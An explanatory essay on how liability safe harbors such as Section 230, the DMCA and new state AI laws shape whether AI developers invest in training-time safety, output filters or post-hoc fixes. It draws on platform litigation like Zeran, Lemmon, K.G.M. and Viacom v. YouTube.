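# How Liability Safe Harbors Shape Where AI Developers Put Safety Controls

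## What a liability safe harbor is, and where an AI developer can place a safety control

A liability safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a company from lawsuits, usually if the company meets stated conditions. The best-known examples cover online platforms, and they influenced what the platforms built. A company has more reason to run a complaints desk, for example, if doing so earns it protection than if it is protected regardless. Courts are now hearing the first cases about what AI chatbots and image generators produce, and legislators have proposed safe harbors for the makers of these systems. The terms of that protection may affect whether a developer spends money on training, on filters around the model or on repairs after a complaint.

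Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want to end their life, and a few messages later asks a factual question about tall buildings. The chatbot answers it. From almost anyone else the question would be innocent, and here the answer could help someone die. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses a case much like this one. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model, could have acted at three points. Before release it could have tested how often the model answers in this way and trained it to respond differently, which is a training-time control. During the conversation, software outside the model could have held the answer back and shown a crisis line instead. That is an output filter. And once somebody reported the harm, the developer could have changed the model, added a block or taken the product down, all of which count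 as post-hoc remediation. (The company that offers a model to users, the deployer, may be a different firm. Here one company is both.)

### What a company owes without protection

A safe harbor is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents, so its value depends on background liability, which is what the company would owe without it.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must ordinarily show that the defendant owed a duty, breached it and thereby caused a legally recognized injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. The standard example is products liability, which applies to commercial sellers of defective products.

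A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The American Law Institute's summary of the law, reproduced by Open Casebook, distinguishes it from a manufacturing defect and from inadequate instructions. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would generally require the injured person to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. So in the suicide example, a negligence claim depends on how the developer behaved, and a design claim on whether a safer chatbot was feasible. In practice the two claims are similar, as Ramakrishnan points out, because courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness.

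This background liability is uncertain in some cases and absent in others. No state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a "product", although a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot is one. Negligence law also seldom compensates purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's sales chatbot may have no claim against the developer. A safe harbor for such cases would protect the developer from almost nothing, so few developers would do much to qualify for it.

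A company's wealth also limits how much liability can motivate it to spend on safety. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk, better ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and the full set costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He concludes that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive sets, since a careful company can escape liability. The arithmetic supports this for the middle set at most. The developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so its expected loss with the basic measures is $50 million. The middle set costs $40 million more and could pay for itself if a court would probably accept it as reasonable care. The full set costs $190 million more, to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. A purely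 self-interested company would not buy it, even though it is easily the best of the three for society. Safe harbors have the same limit, because such a company would not spend more to qualify for protection than it expected to lose from the liability removed.

### Four forms of protection

Unconditional immunity protects a company from a class of claims whether or not it took care. The closest example is Section 230, the 1996 American statute on online platforms. As courts read it, a message board's operator is not liable for a user's defamatory post, even after refusing the victim's request to remove it. This kind of immunity gives a company no legal reason to install or avoid a safety control.

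A conditional safe harbor protects only developers who meet its requirements. The RISE Act, another bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would make qualifying developers immune from civil liability for certain errors their AI products make. Its conditions include publishing a model card, a document that describes a model's training data, evaluation, limits and safeguards.

An affirmative defense is a reason why a company should not be liable even if the allegations are true, and FindLaw notes that the defendant must prove it. The Texas Legislature (2025) passed an AI statute, in force since January 1, 2026, that offers something similar. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through, for example, user feedback or its own red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try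 to make the system misbehave. By contrast, the California Legislature (2025) barred defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

The weakest of the four is a rebuttable presumption. If the company followed a named standard, the court assumes it took reasonable care, but the plaintiff can still win by proving otherwise. Presumptions can also favor the plaintiff. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a judge might require the developer to prove it was careful.

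These forms differ in practice in how early they end a lawsuit and who has to prove what. Immunity can end a case before the developer hands over any internal documents. A presumption usually leaves both sides disputing the evidence. The labels for forms between these two are less reliable, because a "safe harbor" works much like an affirmative defense if the company must prove every condition in court.

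Some recent state laws add a right to cure, which is a period for fixing a violation before the state can sue. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that Colorado's governor signed one in 2026. The new law drops its predecessor's affirmative defense, and Byte Back (2026) reports that the state attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure where a cure is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A right to cure alone rewards repair after the fact. Texas also allows 60 days, but it requires some prevention too, since the company must document the cure and update its policies to prevent further violations.

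### How each control works

Training uses a very large collection of text, and the developer's first opportunity to place a safety control is to filter that text. The developer uses keyword rules or a small sorting program to remove documents that, for instance, encourage self-harm. A training program then gives the model the start of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The model cannot learn directly from the removed text, but it may still infer the same ideas from what remains.

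At this stage, a model can do little more than continue a text. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. Human annotators write requests paired with good responses, and the developer trains the model further on those pairs. Because hand-written examples are slow and expensive to produce in bulk, developers also use learning from human feedback. Annotators judge answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and further training moves the assistant toward answers that the reward model scores highly. To cover the suicide example, some training conversations would need to have the warning sign several messages before the dangerous question. All this training makes some answers more likely than others but doesn't install a rule, and users can sometimes get around it with carefully built prompts. Ramakrishnan adds that the protection may degrade over the course of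 a conversation.

An output filter does not change the model's weights. When a request arrives, a classifier (usually a smaller model trained to sort text) scores it for a category such as self-harm. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software refuses the request or directs the user elsewhere. Otherwise, the model writes an answer, which a second check can score before the user sees it. A blocklist is a cruder filter that compares the text with a list of forbidden words or names and misses anything phrased differently. A filter that checks only the latest message will let the question about buildings through, so a useful one has to score the whole conversation, which takes more computation.

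System prompts are a common tool that fits neither description well. They are standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before every conversation. A system prompt sits outside the weights, like a filter, but it works only because training has made the model likely to follow it.

Post-hoc remediation uses mostly the same tools as the earlier controls, but it starts after a user, a lawyer or a regulator has reported a harm. The quickest response is a name block, which stops the chatbot whenever a particular person's name comes up. A patch, such as a new system prompt, an adjusted classifier or a short round of extra fine-tuning, has a broader effect. Retraining repeats some or all of the training on changed data, and withdrawal takes the model out of service.

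### Cost, visibility, records and open weights

| | Training-time control | Output filter | Post-hoc remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly fixed, and due again with each new model | Some fixed cost, then a little for every request | Per complaint, with retraining as a large one-off |
| How easily a court can see it | Poorly, through test results and experts | Easily: it was running or it was not | Easily, from the dates of complaint and repair |
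| Record of what the company knew | Test results from before release | Logs of flagged conversations | The complaint itself |
| After release of the weights | Travels with the model, but others can train it away | Stays behind | Cannot reach copies already downloaded |

A developer with many users can spread the fixed cost of training across them. A small deployer that rents access to someone else's model can sometimes fine-tune a version of it, but a filter will often be cheaper.

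It is debatable how much it matters that training is hard to observe. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can assess a developer without looking inside its model, by examining its policies, release decisions and overall accident rates, as they do with car manufacturers. That seems right for a full negligence trial, but it helps less with a conditional safe harbor, which needs a condition that a judge can check quickly. A judge can easily check whether a developer ran a filter or removed an item within two days, but not whether it trained the model well. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to make filters and deadlines conditions of the safe harbor, even where better training would prevent more harm.

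Records of safety testing can help or hurt a developer in court. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answered a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide by pointing to its safety tests before release. But a test that finds a danger is also evidence that the company knew about it, which helps a plaintiff and can expose the company to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits therefore discourages developers from investigating their own models. The Texas defense for violations found in a company's own testing encourages such investigation, because the testing can qualify the company for protection.

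Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's filters, and anyone with modest technical skill can fine-tune away its trained-in safeguards. The developer cannot monitor or correct the copies. A company that serves a model from its own computers can log how people use it, but the victim of an attack carried out with a downloaded copy may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan calls this a perverse incentive, because the riskier form of release can be harder to sue over. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since releasing the weights can itself be careless.

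### A stored post and a generated answer

Platform law developed around stored items, such as a defamatory post in a host's database. A complaint about the post gives the host specific knowledge, meaning awareness of one particular unlawful item. Once the host deletes the post, later visitors do not see it. Someone may upload it again, but the new copy is a separate item that the host can also find and delete.

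A chatbot's false sentence usually has no such address. The model generates it word by word from its weights, the user's prompt and some randomness. Deleting the conversation removes one copy of the answer but doesn't change the weights, so the next user who asks a similar question may get the same claim in different words. To stop the claim, the company must either filter for all its likely phrasings or change the weights without knowing in advance what else the change will affect. The company is also less likely to receive a complaint than it would be about a public post, which thousands of people may see. Often only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and the person it harms may be someone else.

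This limits how far platform law can apply to generative AI. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argues that generative AI is a continuation of search engines and social media, and that reforming platform liability shields could push its developers to reduce harmful content. The comparison works well for one of his main concerns, the concentration of power in a few firms. But a duty to remove an item on request is hard to apply when there is no stored item to remove.

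### Over-blocking

Filters and removal duties both lead to over-blocking, which is the removal or refusal of lawful and useful material to avoid liability. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives a million answers a day, 100 of them unlawful. A filter that catches 95% of the unlawful answers and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block 95 unlawful answers and about 10,000 lawful ones. If the company pays for every unlawful answer that gets through and nothing for the lawful ones it withholds, it has little reason to reduce over-blocking.

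An intermediary, a service that carries or hosts what other people publish, will suppress more speech for fear of a lawsuit than the speaker would. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, explains why. A person who posts a true accusation against a company on a message board gains something from it, such as revenge, a reputation, or the satisfaction of warning others. The board's operator earns a little advertising revenue and loses almost none of it by deleting one post. The poster also probably knows whether the accusation is true, while the operator has many posts to judge and little time for each. In theory the operator could make users cover its legal costs, but collecting from them is rarely realistic. The same law therefore deters the operator more than the poster, and the operator may delete true reports of corporate wrongdoing along with false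 ones.

The problem remains under notice and takedown, in which a host keeps its protection by removing material promptly after a complaint. Wu expects that hosts may delete whatever anyone complains about, because examining each complaint costs more. Some of the scholars he cites accept that loss in exchange for getting rid of unlawful speech. Others trust customers to abandon a platform that deletes too much, but Wu doubts that this will be enough.

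Wu's argument for immunity applies only partly to AI developers. A developer has as little at stake in any single answer as a message board has in a single post, so it is likely to over-block in the same way. But the argument does not extend immunity to original speakers, and a generated answer often has no other speaker behind it, because the user may have supplied only a question. If the law gave the developer a platform's immunity, the injured person might have nobody to sue.

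## Section 230: immunity without conditions, and the lawsuits over product design

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two defamation suits that had made it legally risky for an online service to moderate its users. In the earlier suit, a competitor of a daily newsletter about the news business sued CompuServe over statements in the newsletter, which CompuServe carried but an outside company wrote and uploaded. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a bookstore, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what the book contained. CompuServe won because it had not reviewed the newsletter.

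Prodigy, a rival service, did moderate what its users wrote. It presented itself as suitable for families, screened messages for offensive words with software, and appointed volunteers who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user of its financial message board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy. A New York state court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that moderating had made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. After the ruling, a service that ignored its users' posts faced less legal risk than one that removed most of the bad ones and missed a few.

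Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, then members of the House of Representatives, thought this was backwards and wrote the provision that became law as Section 230 in February 1996. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", and also protects companies that supply filtering tools. Roughly, (c)(1) covers leaving material up and (c)(2) covers taking it down, although courts have often applied (c)(1) to both. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so copyright needed its own safe harbor.

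Courts could have read subsection (c)(1) more narrowly. A distributor such as a bookstore is not a publisher, but it can still be liable for a book it knows to be defamatory, and Kenneth Zeran argued that America Online (AOL) was in the same position. In April 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Zeran's telephone number. He received a flood of abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that holding a distributor liable after a complaint still treats it as a publisher. It also predicted that if complaints could make AOL liable, AOL would delete whatever people complained about, the over-blocking problem that Wu later analyzed. Other courts followed *Zeran*, so a platform usually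 keeps its protection even when it knows about a specific unlawful post.

### Why platforms moderate anyway

Section 230 permits filtering but does not require it. Platforms still filter a great deal, mostly for commercial reasons. In 2017 large advertisers left YouTube because their ads had appeared beside extremist videos. By the end of that year YouTube was using machine learning to find such videos, and Google had announced that more than 10,000 people across the company would work on content that might break its rules. The threat to revenue was enough to prompt these measures, even though no court had held YouTube liable for the videos.

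Defenders of the immunity can argue that this is the intended result. A service can try a filter and improve it when it misses things, without a plaintiff using the filter to show that the service had become a publisher. Early dismissal also matters a lot to small services. A volunteer-run site may be unable to afford even a lawsuit it would win, and a site like Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, could hardly check every sentence before publishing it.

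Advertisers and users care about some harms much more than others. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace, many of them expecting sex. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times. He sued over the app's design, arguing that it lacked basic features to detect impersonation, but in 2019 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of those claims under Section 230. The ruling left Grindr with no legal reason to help Herrick, and it had little commercial reason to do so because he was no longer a user, while men who answered a fake profile were still using the app.

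Both sides are partly right about the record. Platforms with immunity have still spent heavily on filters where bad content drives away customers. But immunity has done nothing for people whose injuries don't hurt the platform's business, and it gives a company no reason to redesign a feature that is harmful but popular.

### What happened when Congress removed the immunity for sex trafficking

In 2018 Congress withdrew part of the immunity through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which opened platforms to certain civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. The act also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution.

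Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its American personals section within days of the Senate's vote on FOSTA, before the president had signed it. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Ordinary dating advertisements disappeared along with any unlawful ones. Wu's account of intermediaries would predict this, because personals were free to post and earned Craigslist very little, while a single lawsuit could have been extremely expensive. Better filtering was not an obvious alternative, because FOSTA offered no safe harbor for it.

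Few cases followed. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had brought one case under the aggravated form of the new crime, and that a court had dismissed the one claim for damages under the same section. Prosecutors told the auditors that the law was new and that older statutes had served them well. They had used those statutes against Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, which federal authorities seized a few days before FOSTA became law. The office also found that the market had scattered, partly to sites abroad, where evidence was harder for investigators to gather.

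FOSTA shows that the prospect of liability alone can change what a platform offers, at least where the threatened service brings in little money. It is weaker evidence of how much trafficking such a law prevents, because authorities seized Backpage in the same weeks. Craigslist responded by withdrawing the service, the bluntest form of control. An AI developer facing undefined liability for one topic might likewise find it cheapest to make its model refuse the topic.

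### Suing over the design instead of the post

Courts usually apply (c)(1) only if the defendant is an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else provided the information. Part of the defense failed on the third requirement in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content by requiring users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. Whether a chatbot's answer comes from somebody else is a question for the defamation cases. Product design suits focus on the second requirement. Plaintiffs argue that the company breached a duty it had as a maker of products, unrelated to publishing.

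*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) established this route in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 100 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for reaching 100, and that Snap knew or should have known this. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective, but it let the case proceed because Snap had built the filter itself and could have made the app safer without removing or altering anything a user posted.

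In *A.M. v. Omegle* (2022), the plaintiff used the same argument against a service's core function, which was matching strangers at random for video chats. When she was 11, Omegle had matched her with a man in his thirties who then abused her for years. A federal trial court in Oregon held that Section 230 did not bar her design claims, because Omegle could have avoided matching children with adults without reviewing what anyone said. A few months earlier, a federal court in Florida had dismissed claims against Omegle on similar facts. The Oregon case settled in November 2023, and Omegle shut down the same month. Its founder wrote that running the site and fighting its misuse had become too expensive and too stressful.

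#### The verdict in *K.G.M.*

The largest litigation over product design concerns social media addiction, and its first jury verdict came in Los Angeles on March 25, 2026. The plaintiff, whom court documents call K.G.M., began using YouTube when she was six and Instagram at about nine, according to Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial*. She said her addiction to the two platforms led to depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

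The jurors had no agreed definition of social media addiction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026), and the companies disputed that their apps had caused the plaintiff's problems. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Good Morning America (2026) reported that it assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It also awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

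The verdict gives engineers little guidance. The jurors found YouTube negligent "in the design or operation" of its service and found that it failed to give an adequate warning, according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for the company. None of the form's seven questions mentions a feature, so YouTube cannot tell from the answers whether turning off autoplay or giving a clear warning would have been enough.

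Meta asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to what other people had posted and not to the platforms themselves, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported. On June 9, Kuhl denied the companies a new trial. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she wrote that substantial evidence showed that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

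Meta's argument is stronger here than Snap's was in *Lemmon*, because a speedometer on a photo is dangerous whatever the photo shows, while people scroll for hours only if there are posts to see. Still, the *Lemmon* court asked whether the company could have met its duty without removing or changing users' posts, and for several features Meta plainly could. For example, Instagram can stop sending notifications at night without touching any posts. The algorithm that selects and orders posts is a harder case, because choosing what to show people is close to what a publisher does.

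Both companies filed notices of appeal in July (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*). Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that appeals might reduce or overturn the March verdicts. The *K.G.M.* appeal will probably depend on the scope of Section 230, and a California appeals court is unlikely to decide it before 2027.

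#### New Mexico and the Ninth Circuit

A day before the *K.G.M.* verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case based on consumer protection law. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. Such claims are another way around the immunity because a company's own statements about safety are not somebody else's information. A company can avoid this liability by making its product as safe as it claims or by claiming less. On August 7, a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health.

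Three days later, on August 10, the Ninth Circuit refused to stop about 2,400 federal lawsuits over addictive design. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had asked it to rule before trial that Section 230 protected them. The court held that it had no jurisdiction yet. Its reason, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, was that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not confer immunity from being sued. Stanciuc (2026) emphasized in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the ruling left the scope of the law undecided.

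A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230. But if the judge declines, a company in the Ninth Circuit ordinarily has to hand over its documents and go through a trial before it can appeal. That makes the protection less valuable and gives companies a reason to settle.

Meta settled the next big case. Its trial against four states opened in Oakland on August 18, and on August 26 the judge approved an agreement covering nearly all the states. Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if competitors accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement does not end lawsuits by individuals and school districts or set a standard of care for other jurisdictions, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

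The second Los Angeles case, against Meta and Snap, settled before trial. Jury selection started in late October. Meta settled that week, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap then settled with two plaintiffs. Settlements bring money and sometimes new features, but they don't resolve the legal question. The first school district trials in the federal litigation are due in February 2027.

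The financial pressure comes more from the number of cases than from any one of them. Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, which had $201 billion in revenue in 2025. But Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026) reports about 3,300 similar suits in a consolidated California proceeding. If all of them ended like *K.G.M.*, the companies would owe about $20 billion. The actual total will certainly be lower, because lawyers try to put strong cases first and some plaintiffs will lose, but even a fraction of that amount could pay for a lot of redesign.

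### What the platforms changed, and why

Platforms have altered many of the features at issue in these lawsuits. Liability is only one possible reason.

| Change | Legal pressure at the time | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Snap removes the speed filter (June 2021) | The *Lemmon* ruling, a month earlier | Years of bad publicity; Snap said that few people used it |
| YouTube announces that autoplay will be off by default for users aged 13 to 17 (August 2021) | The main wave of addiction suits had not begun | A British code on children's data, enforceable from the next month |
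| Omegle closes (November 2023) | Settlement with A.M. | The cost of running and policing the site |
| Instagram introduces Teen Accounts, private by default and with notifications muted at night (September 2024) | The states' lawsuit, filed in 2023 | Bills in Congress, new European rules, worried parents |
| Meta agrees to time limits and other restrictions for teenagers (August 2026) | The states' trial, then in its second week | A chance to bind competitors to the same limits |

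YouTube's change is the clearest reason not to credit the lawsuits with everything, since it came before most of them and a regulator's deadline better explains its timing. Snap's change is ambiguous evidence because the company lost almost nothing by giving up a feature that few people use. Teen Accounts arrived under so many pressures at once that no one can say how much the lawsuits contributed.

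The 2026 settlement differs because its changes are terms of a court order. Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) also lists a ban on showing teenagers the number of likes, a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and the option of a feed without personalized recommendations. Most of these terms change the product for every teenager before anyone complains. Another term applies after a complaint, requiring Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

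Meta has six months from August 26 to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so it is too early to know whether they help. The Daily Journal reported that the judge worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents will not or cannot supervise them.

Competition is part of the explanation even here. A platform that locks teenagers out after two hours may lose them to another app. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that Meta would be at less of a disadvantage if Google and TikTok made the same changes. About $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on their doing so, which gives the states a reason to press them. Calvert also reports a criticism that some of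 the terms would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. If that criticism is right, lawsuits can lead to design changes that legislatures can't require.

### Research that becomes evidence

Many of the plaintiffs' best documents came from the companies' own staff. K.G.M.'s lawyers said after the verdict that internal documents had shown the jury that executives knew their platforms were hurting children. The states similarly alleged that Meta kept promoting its products to children even as its own research showed harm (Lecher, 2026, *Meta to pay $17 billion*).

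In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked an internal slide stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied, fairly, that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, but a juror is likely to remember the slide.

Some testimony supports Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage such research. In 2025 former researchers told a Senate committee that Meta's lawyers had restricted and suppressed research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this. Plaintiffs in the federal litigation alleged that Meta had ended a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said the study's method was flawed. These are accusations from former employees and opposing lawyers, and nobody has measured how much research companies have dropped because of lawsuits.

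A company that never tested its design could still have lost *K.G.M.* on negligence, because the jurors had to decide whether YouTube knew *or should reasonably have known* that its design was dangerous to minors. Not testing might have been a good defense against punitive damages, however, which made up half of K.G.M.'s $6 million award. In California, punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud, which are much easier to prove with a memo in which an employee describes the danger.

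The rules of evidence add to the problem by favoring fixes made after an injury over the testing that good training depends on. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a design defect, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. California has a similar rule for negligence. Neither rule protects studies the company did before the injury. An AI developer that patches its model after a complaint therefore has some assurance that the patch will not be used against it, but no such assurance about the tests it ran before release.

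Meta's settlement is meant to get around this by giving outsiders access. An independent auditor will report to the states, and an independent foundation will study teenagers' well-being with data from Meta, according to CyberInsider. Meta will find it harder to shelve a study that it does not control. However, the foundation will receive data only from users who agree to share it, and those users may not resemble the teenagers who use the apps most.

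## The US copyright safe harbor: from takedown notices to automatic filters

The copyright safe harbor is Section 512 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Unlike Section 230, it protects a service from damages for its users' infringements only if the service meets a list of conditions. Without that protection, a court can award up to $30,000 for each infringed work, or $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The copyright owner does not have to prove any financial loss.

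The safe harbor's conditions depend on the type of service. An internet service provider (ISP), which only carries data, mainly has to act against customers who infringe repeatedly. A host, which stores what users upload, must also run a notice-and-takedown process.

### How a takedown works

Suppose a photographer finds her picture on someone's blog. She sends a notice to the agent that the blog's host has registered with the US Copyright Office. In it, she must identify the picture and its location, state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized, and declare under penalty of perjury that she owns the copyright or acts for the owner. The host then has to remove the picture "expeditiously", but the statute does not set a deadline in hours or days.

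The host tells the blogger about the removal, and he can send a counter-notice. In it he swears that he believes the removal was a mistake, and he agrees that the photographer may sue him in federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to her and restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days, unless she reports that she has sued.

Both the timing and the penalties favor the person who complains. Even a wrongly removed post stays offline for about two weeks after the counter-notice. A host that removes lawful material in good faith and follows these steps owes the blogger nothing, and the photographer would owe damages for a false notice only if she knew it was false. Wu expected over-blocking under these conditions.

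Hosts and ISPs must also adopt and "reasonably implement" a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Congress did not define either phrase. It also required services to accommodate any standard technical measures for protecting copyright that the industries agreed on, but they have never agreed on any.

Section 512 expressly does not require a service to monitor its users or search for infringement. A host can qualify for the safe harbor with a registered agent, enough staff to handle takedown notices and a policy on repeat infringers. The statute therefore rewards hosts for removing infringing material promptly but gives them no additional protection for using a filter to block it at upload.

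### What counts as knowledge

A host can lose its protection even if nobody sends a notice. To keep it, the host must act once it has actual knowledge of infringing material or is aware of facts that make infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. The courts had to decide how specific that awareness must be.

Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007 over tens of thousands of clips. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material, and Viacom argued that these estimates showed YouTube knew about the infringement. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York held that both actual knowledge and red flag knowledge must concern particular items, so an estimate about the whole site does not count as either. A host has actual knowledge if it knows that a specific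 clip infringes, and red flag knowledge if it knows facts that would make the infringement in a specific clip obvious to a reasonable person.

The court nevertheless revived the case, partly because of a 2006 report by Jawed Karim, one of YouTube's founders, which listed well-known television shows whose clips were still on the site and suggested removing blatantly illegal content. The court said a jury could find that the report showed knowledge of specific infringements, so by looking for infringing clips, Karim had created evidence against YouTube. YouTube won again in the trial court in 2013 because Viacom could not show which clips YouTube had known about, and the companies settled the next year.

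The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *UMG v. Shelter Capital* (2013), a case about Veoh, a smaller video site. Universal Music argued that Veoh must have known of infringement because it hosted music videos without a license from any major music company. The court replied that if such general knowledge were enough, the safe harbor would protect almost nobody. It also held that a host does not lose protection merely because it can find and remove material. This was reassuring for sites that, like Veoh, had installed a filter. Veoh won the case, but it had gone bankrupt in 2010.

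The specific-knowledge rule spares hosts an impossible duty, but it also discourages them from searching by hand. If an employee looks through 1,000 uploads and recognizes 50 as pirated, the company must remove all 50. If any stay up, a plaintiff can ask what the employee saw. If nobody looks, the company usually has no duty to act until a notice arrives. Courts have weakened this incentive in two ways. A host that deliberately avoids confirming a particular infringement counts as knowing about it. And in a 2016 case against Vimeo, another video site, the New York appeals court held that a host does not have red flag knowledge merely because an employee watched a video with a famous song in it.

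Copyright owners believe that such rulings have left the red flag provision with almost no effect, and the Copyright Office largely agreed in 2020. Filtering software avoids part of the problem because it can block a match without any employee learning of it.

### Why YouTube built a filter anyway

In February 2007, Viacom sent YouTube a single notice covering about 100,000 videos, and YouTube took down nearly all of them by the next business day. That satisfied the statute, but anyone could upload the clips again, and each new copy needed a new notice. YouTube launched the system it now calls Content ID in October 2007, seven months after Viacom sued.

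The volume of takedown requests has since grown far beyond what people could read. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that copyright owners and their agents asked Google to remove more than 5 billion web addresses from Search in 2025. Fifteen years earlier, the yearly total was 250,000 notices. One company, Link-Busters, submitted over 3.2 billion of the addresses. Google removed about 54%. Another 35% were not yet in its index, so Google put them on a list to keep them out of future results. The takedown system now works partly as a filter.

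YouTube also had reason to fear losing in court, because in 2007 nobody knew how judges would interpret the statute's knowledge rules, and it took years to find out. YouTube's filter, Content ID, reduced that risk even though it earned the company no added protection under the statute. Viacom did not seek damages for the period after Content ID was in place.

YouTube also had a financial reason to build a filter. In 2006, Warner Music had agreed to license its catalog in return for a share of advertising revenue, and YouTube had promised technology to identify Warner's songs. YouTube needed to know which videos contained a song in order to share the revenue from it. Viacom complained that YouTube was withholding filtering from companies that would not grant licenses. If true, this suggests that YouTube saw the filter as a bargaining tool as well as a safeguard.

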